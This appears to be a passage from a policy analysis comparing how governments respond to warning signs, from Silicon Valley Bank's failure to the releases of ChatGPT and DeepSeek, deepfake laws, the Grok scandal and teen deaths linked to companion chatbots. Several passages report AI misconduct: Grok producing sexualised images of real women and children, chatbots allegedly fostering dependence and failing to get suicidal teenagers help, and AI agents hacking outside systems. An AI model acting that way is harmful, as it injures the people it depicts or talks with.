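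Regulators had reasons to hesitate about triggers. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, told the GAO that the measures relevant to past crises might not matter in the next one. The public might also see the triggers as limits on lending. Fed officials wanted examiners to be free to judge each bank on its circumstances. The GAO answers that rules can set a minimum and still let supervisors act sooner, which seems right. A trigger that misses a new kind of danger does harm only if supervisors treat the lack of a warning as proof of safety.

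### The countercyclical buffer

The other attempt to tie readings to action drew on the BIS's research. After the crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, created an extra layer of capital that national authorities can require banks to build up when lending grows too fast. Authorities release it in bad times so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out a guide with three steps. An authority first divides all credit to households and non-financial companies by gross domestic product (GDP). It then subtracts the ratio's long-term trend, estimated from past data only, to get the credit gap. Finally it converts the gap into a buffer. With a gap of 2 percentage points or less, the guide gives no buffer. From 10 points upwards it gives 2.5%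 of risk-weighted assets, and in between it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Suppose credit is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%. The gap is 6 percentage points, halfway between the two thresholds, so the buffer is 2.5% × 4/8, or 1.25%. A bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital. Between the thresholds, the buffer adjusts smoothly and proportionally, as Jones and Baumgartner's ideal government would.

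The committee chose the credit gap because it outperformed the other indicators tested, typically rising well above trend before the most serious crises. House and share prices also rose, but they began falling back towards trend long before trouble started, which would have led authorities to release the buffer too early. But the tests included the crisis that had just happened, and an indicator chosen to fit past crises may do worse with new ones. The gap can also rise because GDP is falling. A long credit boom pulls up the trend, so the gap can stay negative for years afterwards. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts many such criticisms but defends the gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

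Partly for these reasons, the guide is only advice. The committee told authorities to use judgement and said the guide need not play a dominant role. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2019) calls this approach "guided discretion".

Authorities have used that discretion freely, setting buffers both above and below the guide. By the end of 2019 about a dozen European countries had introduced or announced a buffer, in many cases when the guide gave zero. Britain, for example, required 1% although its credit gap was deeply negative. China's gap reached about 30 points in 2016, three times the level at which the guide gives the full 2.5%, but China required no buffer. Hong Kong was one of the few places to follow the guide closely, and raised its buffer in steps to 2.5% by 2019. The Fed kept the US buffer at zero throughout.

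China's choice is only weak evidence of inaction bias, the tendency of officials to put off a measure whose drawbacks are immediate and whose benefits are distant and uncertain. Raising the buffer fits that description, since banks complain as soon as an authority does it and nobody can point to the crisis it prevented. But this is a single case, China had other tools for restraining credit, and no general banking collapse followed.

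Better evidence comes from the economists Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang, who compared dozens of countries. Those with a financial stability committee that had strong powers and few member agencies were more likely to use the buffer, and their decisions were more sensitive to credit growth. If the economic data alone drove these decisions, it should matter less who made them. But countries that take financial risk seriously may also create stronger committees, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

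Authorities released buffers much faster than they had built them. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Britain, Sweden and several other countries cut theirs to zero within days. This is partly by design, since banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while cuts take effect immediately. Relaxing a rule during a panic also takes less courage than tightening one during a boom. Some authorities have since adopted a buffer above zero for normal times, such as 2% in Britain. An official who does nothing then leaves the protection in place, so inaction bias helps to preserve it.

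### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

Supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023.

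| Date | Sign | What supervisors did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Examiners issue six findings on the bank's access to cash | Keep its liquidity rating satisfactory |
| May 2022 | Examiners call its risk management ineffective | Downgrade its governance in August |
| From July 2022 | Bank repeatedly fails its own liquidity stress test | Treat the shortfall as an operational matter |
| November 2022 | Examiners find its interest-rate models unreliable | Plan a downgrade but do not finish it |
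| February 2023 | Fed staff name the bank in a briefing on rising rates | No clear change in supervision |

Supervisors also spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement requiring the bank to fix its problems. The bank failed before they delivered it.

The count of 31 findings overstates how much evidence supervisors had of the danger that destroyed the bank, because some findings concerned other matters, such as cybersecurity. According to the GAO, examiners issued 67 findings to the bank between 2018 and 2022, 15 of them on liquidity or risk management. Those 15 should still have been enough to prompt firmer action, especially once interest rates started rising.

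In its review, the Fed blamed a supervisory approach that was too deliberative and sought consensus while evidence continued to accumulate. The bank's satisfactory rating from its days as a smaller firm also shaped examiners' expectations. When examiners found basic problems in November 2021, they wondered whether it was reasonable to change a rating only a few months old. Supervisors therefore recorded weak warning signs but had no agreed point at which the signs together required action. The GAO found that the Fed's procedures required examiners to consider the number of open findings but didn't specify how many were too many.

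Supervisors had one trigger for action but did not apply it. Silicon Valley Bank violated a liquidity regulation by failing its stress tests, which according to the Fed's review should have led to an order for immediate action. Supervisors avoided that by calling the shortfall "operational". A pre-committed trigger still depends on someone to classify the reading, and that person may have the same reasons to delay as an official with no trigger.

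Prompt corrective action was never triggered. The parent company's capital ratio was 12% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the minimum for a well-capitalised bank. Accounting rules let the bank leave out most of the fall in its bonds' value, although by 2026 an independent review had concluded that these unrecognised losses exceeded its capital. The rules in force before 2019 would have made the bank count $1.9 billion of them, but this would have cut the ratio only to a little over 10%. Those rules would have been more useful on liquidity. The Fed's review estimates that under them the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. This supports the GAO's case for triggers based on measures other than capital, though a bank facing stricter rules might have behaved differently or stayed small enough to avoid them.

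On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected withdrawals of over $100 billion more on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning. On Sunday 12 March, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, another lender with many uninsured deposits. That evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that they would protect every depositor at both banks, and the Fed offered to lend other banks the face value of bonds they pledged. Officials did more that weekend than they had during the previous year of issuing findings. They used existing legal powers, so Congress did not have to vote. That month the FDIC estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $22.5 billion.

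### The reforms by 2026

In July 2023 US regulators proposed stricter capital rules that would have made banks with at least $100 billion in assets count some unrecognised bond losses against their capital. Banks campaigned against the proposal, which also contained many changes unrelated to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, and in September 2024 the Fed said it would rewrite the proposal. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, still expected to finalise the capital rules "shortly".

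Supervision changed sooner. In August 2023 the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement whenever a serious concern remained uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to escalate. Under that rule, examiners would have had to consider enforcement against Signature Bank as early as 2019, but they took none until the day before the bank failed. The Fed agreed with the GAO that the Fed's escalation procedures should be clearer.

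By 2026 officials disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Fed's 2023 review partly blamed looser regulation after 2018, when Congress and the Fed raised the size at which banks face tougher standards. In September 2026 Bowman announced the first results of a review the Fed had commissioned from the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports Starling's conclusion that supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Starling concluded that the 2018 changes had not caused supervisors' delays, which it attributed to unclear authority and a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than risking a mistake. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history to justify deregulation. *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed* (Appel, 2026) blames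 decisions by the Fed's board.

The two reviews' findings conflict less than the politicians' views. According to the 2023 review, the higher size threshold delayed tougher supervision of the bank by at least three years. The threshold cannot directly explain why supervisors hesitated in 2022, when the bank was already above it. But staff told the 2023 reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting, which could have produced the caution that Starling describes. Outsiders could not check Starling's reasoning in September because the Fed did not release the full report.

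In response, the Fed now requires examination teams to send senior officials a monthly report of any matter on which they were unsure whether to act, which should bring doubts to somebody with authority before they become certainties. But Bowman has also moved to cut the supervision division by about 30%, and Berry (2026) reports in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* that the Fed plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply.

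## ChatGPT and DeepSeek: product releases that governments reacted to

Two of the AI events that drew the strongest government reactions harmed nobody when they happened, unlike the run on Silicon Valley Bank. The American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Both releases were capability demonstrations, meaning they showed what an AI system could do.

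Experts learned little from ChatGPT, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022 and developers could already pay to use similar ones. But ChatGPT reached a much larger audience. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) gives an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

This audience learned what to worry about from two open letters. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. The Jerusalem Post reported that Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures had signed the letter. No leading company paused. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics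 and nuclear war. The letters got only attention, the lowest rung of the response ladder, though politicians in Brussels and London later cited such warnings as reasons to act.

### The EU had already started drafting

The European Union was writing its AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, so the drafts show fairly precisely what changed. The Act mostly regulated systems by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants, but a general-purpose system has no single use. Lee and Chaudhry note in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that the European Commission's original proposal did not mention such systems.

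| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No mention |
| November 2021 | Draft by member states | Exempt unless somebody gives it a regulated use |
| May 2022 | Revised draft by member states | Duties if it might serve a high-risk use |
| 6 December 2022 | Member states' agreed position | Duties left to a later act |
| June 2023 | Parliament's version | Duties for the underlying models themselves |
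| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for all such models, and more for the most powerful |

The Council of the EU's May 2022 draft, *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), came six months before ChatGPT. It would have made developers manage risks, document their systems and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. But a large gap would have let developers escape these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse.

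Member states then became more cautious. Their agreed position left the details to a later measure, which would follow a consultation and an impact assessment (*Council of EU*, 2022). They adopted the position six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have influenced the text much.

Four months later, the mood in the Parliament had changed. In a call to action published through the European Parliament (2023), twelve members working on the act wrote that recent advances had prompted them to "pause and reflect on our work". They rejected some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its central message, and promised rules specifically for foundation models, the broadly trained models behind products such as ChatGPT. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Table.Media in *AI rapporteur* (2023) that the previous autumn governments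 had thought it too early to regulate such models, but that "the reality has changed since the fall".

Several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted the Parliament's approach that autumn. According to Gstrein and colleagues, negotiators settled the matter on 8 December 2023 after an unprecedented 36-hour session. Under the final law, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must normally also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers can no longer avoid these duties by including a line in the instructions.

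General-purpose AI was thus already on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT. The chatbot's release led lawmakers to replace a promise of later rules with rules in the law itself, which apply to models whatever their use. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025, 32 months after the release. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines, which put them on the top rung. By December 2026 it was reportedly preparing its first formal investigations, over AI agents that had hacked outside systems.

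### Washington moved faster and kept less

The US government had also worked on AI before ChatGPT, though that work had produced less law. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in 2019, and the Biden White House published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, cited the blueprint in Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024) as evidence that the administration had been "into AI even before ChatGPT".

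Buchanan described three steps from 2023. In May, the president and vice-president brought company heads to the White House to discuss voluntary commitments. In July, the companies agreed to have outsiders attack their systems to find weaknesses before release, and to publish reports on the results. OpenAI had already published such a report with GPT-4 in March. In October, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for national emergencies, to make developers of the most powerful models give the government their safety test results.

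*Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reports how officials explained the order. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled Biden saying that they could not move at a normal government pace. Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, said the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" after seeing fake images of himself and hearing cloned voices. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. A Tom Cruise film with a rogue AI as its villain apparently added to his worries.

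The order followed a wave of new AI products, of which ChatGPT was the best known, so it can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone. Fake images and cloned voices come from other kinds of AI. Labour and civil rights groups were also pressing for action against harms such as discrimination, and Congress was not close to passing a law.

An executive order needs only one signature, so it can be made and undone quickly. Biden's AI order put a binding rule in place eleven months after ChatGPT's release, well before the EU did. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting regulation it had proposed the previous September. Three days later he signed a replacement that, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, effectively ended the testing requirements.

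Parts of the order outlasted it. The order had applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that this threshold inspired similar ones in state bills. The US AI Safety Institute, set up at the same time, continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### Britain's taskforce changed its purpose

Sanchez-Graells recounts in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do* that Britain had chosen a light-touch approach to AI regulation before ChatGPT, in a July 2022 policy paper. ChatGPT did not change this approach, and in October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was still criticising the "rush to regulate" on principle.

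The UK government changed the job of its small AI taskforce during 2023. *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, from April, describes a taskforce that would build "sovereign capabilities", spread the use of AI and run pilots in public services. It mentions safety throughout, but largely as a way to win the trust of potential users. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which would test models for risks ranging from bias to "humanity losing control of AI completely", according to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

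In between, on 24 May, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That declaration came out six days after the meeting, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's sources conflated two events. That day's official statement does show that the group discussed "existential threats". Sunak also got the companies to agree to let the taskforce test models before release.

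That agreement was vague. Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its developer's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials settled for testing through a chat interface, on condition that the companies did not log the tests. The institute is hard to place on the response ladder. Its £100 million in funding fits the top rung, but it belongs on the second because it had no power to compel companies and relied on their cooperation.

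The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was also on the second rung. The United States, China and other governments signed a declaration that AI could cause serious harm and that they should work together on it. Companies again promised early access for testing, but *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that they gave few details.

| Response to ChatGPT | Already under way | Highest rung by 2026 | What was left in 2026 |
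|---|---|---|---|
| EU model rules | Drafts since 2021 | Enforceable rule | In force |
| US company commitments | Some companies published test reports | Voluntary | Companies still publish reports |
| US executive order | Non-binding blueprint | Binding rule | Revoked, with its threshold echoed in state bills |
| Bletchley summit | Nothing comparable | Voluntary | Later summits dropped "safety" from their names |
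| UK institute | Taskforce to promote AI | Voluntary, with public money | Renamed the AI Security Institute |

### DeepSeek and the market

R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model underneath R1 cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. On 27 January 2025, investors decided that AI might need fewer expensive chips than they had thought, and shares in Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then.

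DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure in December with an earlier model, and markets barely moved. They fell a month later, after R1 appeared and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart. This looks a lot like the office in the first section that ignores a sign until something more obvious happens. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the summer.

Governments' quickest response was to restrict DeepSeek's app. Within two weeks of the market's fall, Italy's privacy regulator had blocked it, and Australia, Taiwan, Texas and several South Korean ministries had barred it from official devices. These binding rules came far faster than anything that followed ChatGPT, but they were narrow and easy to copy. Many governments had already banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from official devices, and the Italian regulator had blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023. The official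 reasons mostly concerned user data and Chinese access to it, and rarely what the model could do.

Chip exports were a harder question, because both sides could cite DeepSeek's success. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Critics saw a strong Chinese model as proof that the controls had failed. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that were legal to export until the rules tightened in late 2023, and that a company this efficient would do more with better chips.

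The United States then tightened its chip export controls before loosening them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. In May it scrapped a Biden rule that would have limited chip exports to much of the world. In July it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. If DeepSeek had persuaded Washington that it must deny China chips, that view lasted less than a year. Trade talks with Beijing and lobbying by Nvidia are more likely explanations for the later decisions.

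### Did DeepSeek turn policy towards competition?

Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day the market fell. Two weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Told in that order, these events make it look as if a Chinese breakthrough scared governments into being less cautious.

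DeepSeek cannot have started governments' turn from AI safety toward competition, because the turn began before R1 was released. The Republican Party promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so on the day R1 came out, a week before the market reacted to the model. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024. France had already named its summit the AI Action Summit, and Britain published a plan to speed up AI adoption a week before R1. DeepSeek gave people who already wanted to compete a better argument, and may have made it harder for anyone else to object.

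DeepSeek's release did not end efforts to restrain AI either. According to CSIS, California and New York both enacted safety laws for the most powerful models later in 2025, though these were milder than the bill vetoed in 2024. DeepSeek's clearest effect on a safety institution was that the renamed US AI Safety Institute evaluated its models. The evaluation, published in September 2025, found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security.

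### An alarm without instructions

ChatGPT convinced a great many people at once that AI mattered, creating the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thought no AI development would create in time. But there was no known remedy to apply, and people disagreed about what to do. Officials facing a bank run, by contrast, knew how to stop it, and they knew what to ban once scientists had explained the ozone hole.

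Governments mostly did more of what they were already doing. The EU added a chapter to its AI law, Britain avoided passing an AI law, and the White House used executive power because Congress was deadlocked. China had issued rules on AI-generated media five days before ChatGPT's release. In August 2023 it added binding rules for public chatbots, including a requirement that output reflect "core socialist values". All four were reacting to the same wave of products, so the products can't explain the differences. This comparison is better evidence for the influence of existing politics than the change in Washington between 2023 and 2025, when both the president and the technology changed.

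However, politics explains the form of these responses better than it explains their subject. Britain's plans of April 2023 did not point to a state laboratory that would test for loss of control. The government most likely created one because well-known scientists and company heads were warning ministers about that risk. When an alarm does not indicate what to do, the first people to offer a proposal can shape the response. A demonstration of a particular danger can also lead a government to depart from its existing politics. In 2026 the Trump administration, which had scrapped Biden's testing rules, considered reviewing models before release after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved unusually good at finding software flaws.

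## Deepfakes and chatbot-related deaths: harm to identifiable people

After ChatGPT's release, officials had no obvious thing to forbid. It was easier to see what to forbid when AI harmed particular people, such as a teenager whose classmate made fake nude pictures of her. Since 2023, three kinds of incident have led to binding rules: a cloned voice in an election, sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) and deaths linked to chatbots. The fastest rule took less than three weeks, mostly because it relied on an existing law.

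### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's urged them to skip the primary. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone calls, ruled that callers need the recipient's consent to use an AI-generated voice. The ruling took effect that day, 18 days after the calls.

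The FCC's ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), shows how little remained to be decided. A 1991 law already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and the commission confirmed that a cloned voice is artificial. It had suggested this reading in November 2023, when it opened an inquiry into AI calls. On 16 January, five days before the fake Biden call, 26 state attorneys general urged it to adopt that reading. The telecoms industry's trade group also wanted this, and no commenter objected.

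The incident therefore explains the date of the ruling better than its content. *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, attributes the chairwoman's proposal to both the incident and the attorneys general. The chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, also mentioned a fake Tom Hanks advertisement, a "vile video" of Taylor Swift and scams that imitate people's grandchildren. The FCC might well have issued the same ruling later in 2024 without the Biden call, although agencies sometimes leave inquiries open for years.

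AI robocalls remain legal with consent, as *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) points out, so news that the FCC had made them illegal was exaggerated. The punishments for the calls mimicking Biden didn't depend on the FCC's ruling. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, $6 million under a law against falsifying caller ID. WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024) reports that the phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC had already fined two men $5.1 million over robocalls meant to suppress votes in 2020. In June 2025, a jury acquitted Kramer, who said he wanted to warn people about AI, of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025).

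Proposals that needed a new law made much less progress. Within days of the calls, members of Congress proposed higher penalties for robocalls that use AI to impersonate people. Almost two years later, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2025) still listed a bill with that aim as only introduced, along with a bill to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates.

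### Schoolgirls, Taylor Swift and the Take It Down Act

Experts had known for years that people mostly used deepfakes for pornography. In 2019 the research company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it could find online were pornographic, and that the victims were women. Congress left the response to this gradual warning largely to the states.

In October 2023, students in Texas and New Jersey used AI tools to make fake nude images of girls at their schools, including Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani, both 14. Three months later, explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, where one post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it.

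Swift's case led within a week to the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would have let victims sue the people who made or shared such images. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. Congress instead enacted the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Senator Ted Cruz introduced it in June 2024. He said Berry and her mother inspired it when they visited his office after Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to take down a fake image of Berry (Fortune, 2025). At the signing he credited Berry, Mani and two other campaigners, none of them celebrities, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*.

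President Trump signed the act on 19 May 2025, 19 months after the school incidents, and platforms had another year to set up a removal process. Of the dozens of federal AI bills on Steptoe's list in December 2025, it was the only one that had become law.

Cruz's account isn't conclusive, because politicians like to credit sympathetic constituents. Many states had already banned such images, which gave Congress models to copy. Melania Trump lobbied for the bill in March 2025, and the House passed it the next month by 409 votes to 2. Her support may explain why the House finally acted, but the Senate had first passed the bill in December 2024, before her husband returned to office. Swift's case had also made the problem familiar to legislators who had never heard of Berry.

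Even so, the ordinary cases seem to have done more to bring about this law than the famous one, though it is less clear that their growing number mattered. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects US reports of child sexual abuse material, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. That increase would have helped persuade anyone who doubted that the problem was spreading, but Cruz's account of how the bill began is about one family.

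Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small and colleagues, people gave an average of $2.38 to help a named hungry girl, but $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger affecting millions. A larger replication published in 2023 found no such effect, so it would be unwise to rely much on the effect. Families of victims have practical advantages even if the effect isn't real, because they can visit a senator, testify at a hearing and explain which company ignored them.

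### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok, which is built into X, an image-editing feature. Users quickly began asking it to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. In a sample of Grok's images studied by the non-profit AI Forensics, women made up 81% of the scantily clad people, and few of the people in the sample were public figures (Computer Weekly, 2026).

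The scandal involved many ordinary victims, but only one product and one famous owner. The number of victims had been growing for years on obscure websites, but on X the problem became widely visible within days, including to the politicians and journalists who used the site.

| Government | Response | What it already had |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January 2026, then restored it within weeks | Powers to block websites |
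| Britain | Activated a ban on making or requesting such images, and investigated X | Offence passed in 2025 |
| European Union | Investigated X and banned AI "nudification" systems from December 2026 | Amendments to the AI Act under negotiation |
| United States | Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act again in January 2026 | Same bill, passed by the Senate in 2024 |

Britain could move quickly because Parliament had already legislated. Compliance Week's *U.K. regulators move to curb AI nudification tools* (2026) notes that a 2025 act had created the intimate-image offence, but ministers had not yet brought it into force. On 12 January the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said they would do so that week, citing concerns about Grok (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK presses Ofcom on X's Grok probe timeline, prepares for intimate-image offenses*). Kendall also promised to outlaw supplying tools designed to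 make such images, saying that violence against women and girls mattered as much online as offline (The Star, 2026, *UK regulator opens probe into X over sexualised AI imagery*). The government had announced that plan in December, before the scandal. Existing law did not satisfy every victim, and in July the MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

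The EU's response is the clearest case of the scandal changing the content of a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act for business. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) reports that nobody had meant the amendments to address sexual deepfakes. But in March 2026 the Commission admitted that existing EU law did not ban AI systems capable of making them, and four countries threatened to block the amendments unless they included a ban. Negotiators agreed on one in May. It covers systems built to make sexual deepfakes and general systems sold without reasonable safeguards against making them, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

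According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the same deal postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. European governments were therefore willing to add a strict rule about one visible harm while delaying broader rules about harms that had drawn less public outcry. Deepfake pornography sites had also targeted 60 members of the European Parliament themselves, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

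The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. That afternoon, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but X's record under an earlier law is another reason to worry about enforcement. Vergnolle points out that the EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services. None of X's three annual reports covered Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk. The duty to act on risks did little good because X had omitted risks or rated them low, much as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had called its failed stress tests "operational".

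The Commission's investigation of X was still open in December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. That is a fair question about X but a weaker objection to new rules for small nudification sites, because the duty to assess such risks applies only to very large platforms and search engines.

### Deaths and companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died in April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both families argued that the chatbots had encouraged their sons to depend on them and had failed to get the boys help. In January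 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death.

An earlier warning came in March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. A Belgian minister called it a serious precedent, but no chatbot law followed. Unlike Garcia, his family stayed anonymous and did not campaign publicly. He was also an adult, and far fewer people used chatbots then, so it's impossible to say which difference mattered.

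| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI |
| January 2025 | California senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| May 2025 | New York enacts rules for companion chatbots |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops open-ended chats for under-18s |

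SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. A chatbot must tell users it is not human if they could reasonably think otherwise. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep sexually explicit content away from them. People harmed by a violation can sue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill just under a year after Garcia's lawsuit, citing young people harmed by unregulated technology. Padilla had introduced the bill three months before Raine died, so Raine's death can't have prompted it, though his parents' lawsuit may have won it some votes.

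Sixteen days after the Raine lawsuit, the FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered companies including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI to explain how they measured and limited harm to children. The lawsuit was one likely reason, but there were others. In mid-August Reuters had revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and senators and state attorneys general had demanded action. The inquiry imposed no new limits on chatbots.

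Officials had less evidence of cause and effect for chatbot-related deaths than for deepfakes. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations showing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect, and others may have received useful help from it. A count of deaths among users is therefore weak evidence of whether chatbots raise or lower the risk. The lawsuits rely instead on transcripts, which can show how a chatbot responded to somebody in danger but not what would have happened without it. A government can require chatbots to refer users to a crisis line without resolving that question, because a referral costs little and may save a life.

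Burdensome restrictions are harder to justify on the same evidence. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred children from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might amount to a total ban for minors. Technology companies had lobbied hard against AB 1064, whereas legislators had weakened SB 243 enough that some child-safety groups withdrew their support. The same governor had heard about the same deaths, so the outcomes must have differed mainly because of what the bills contained and who opposed them.

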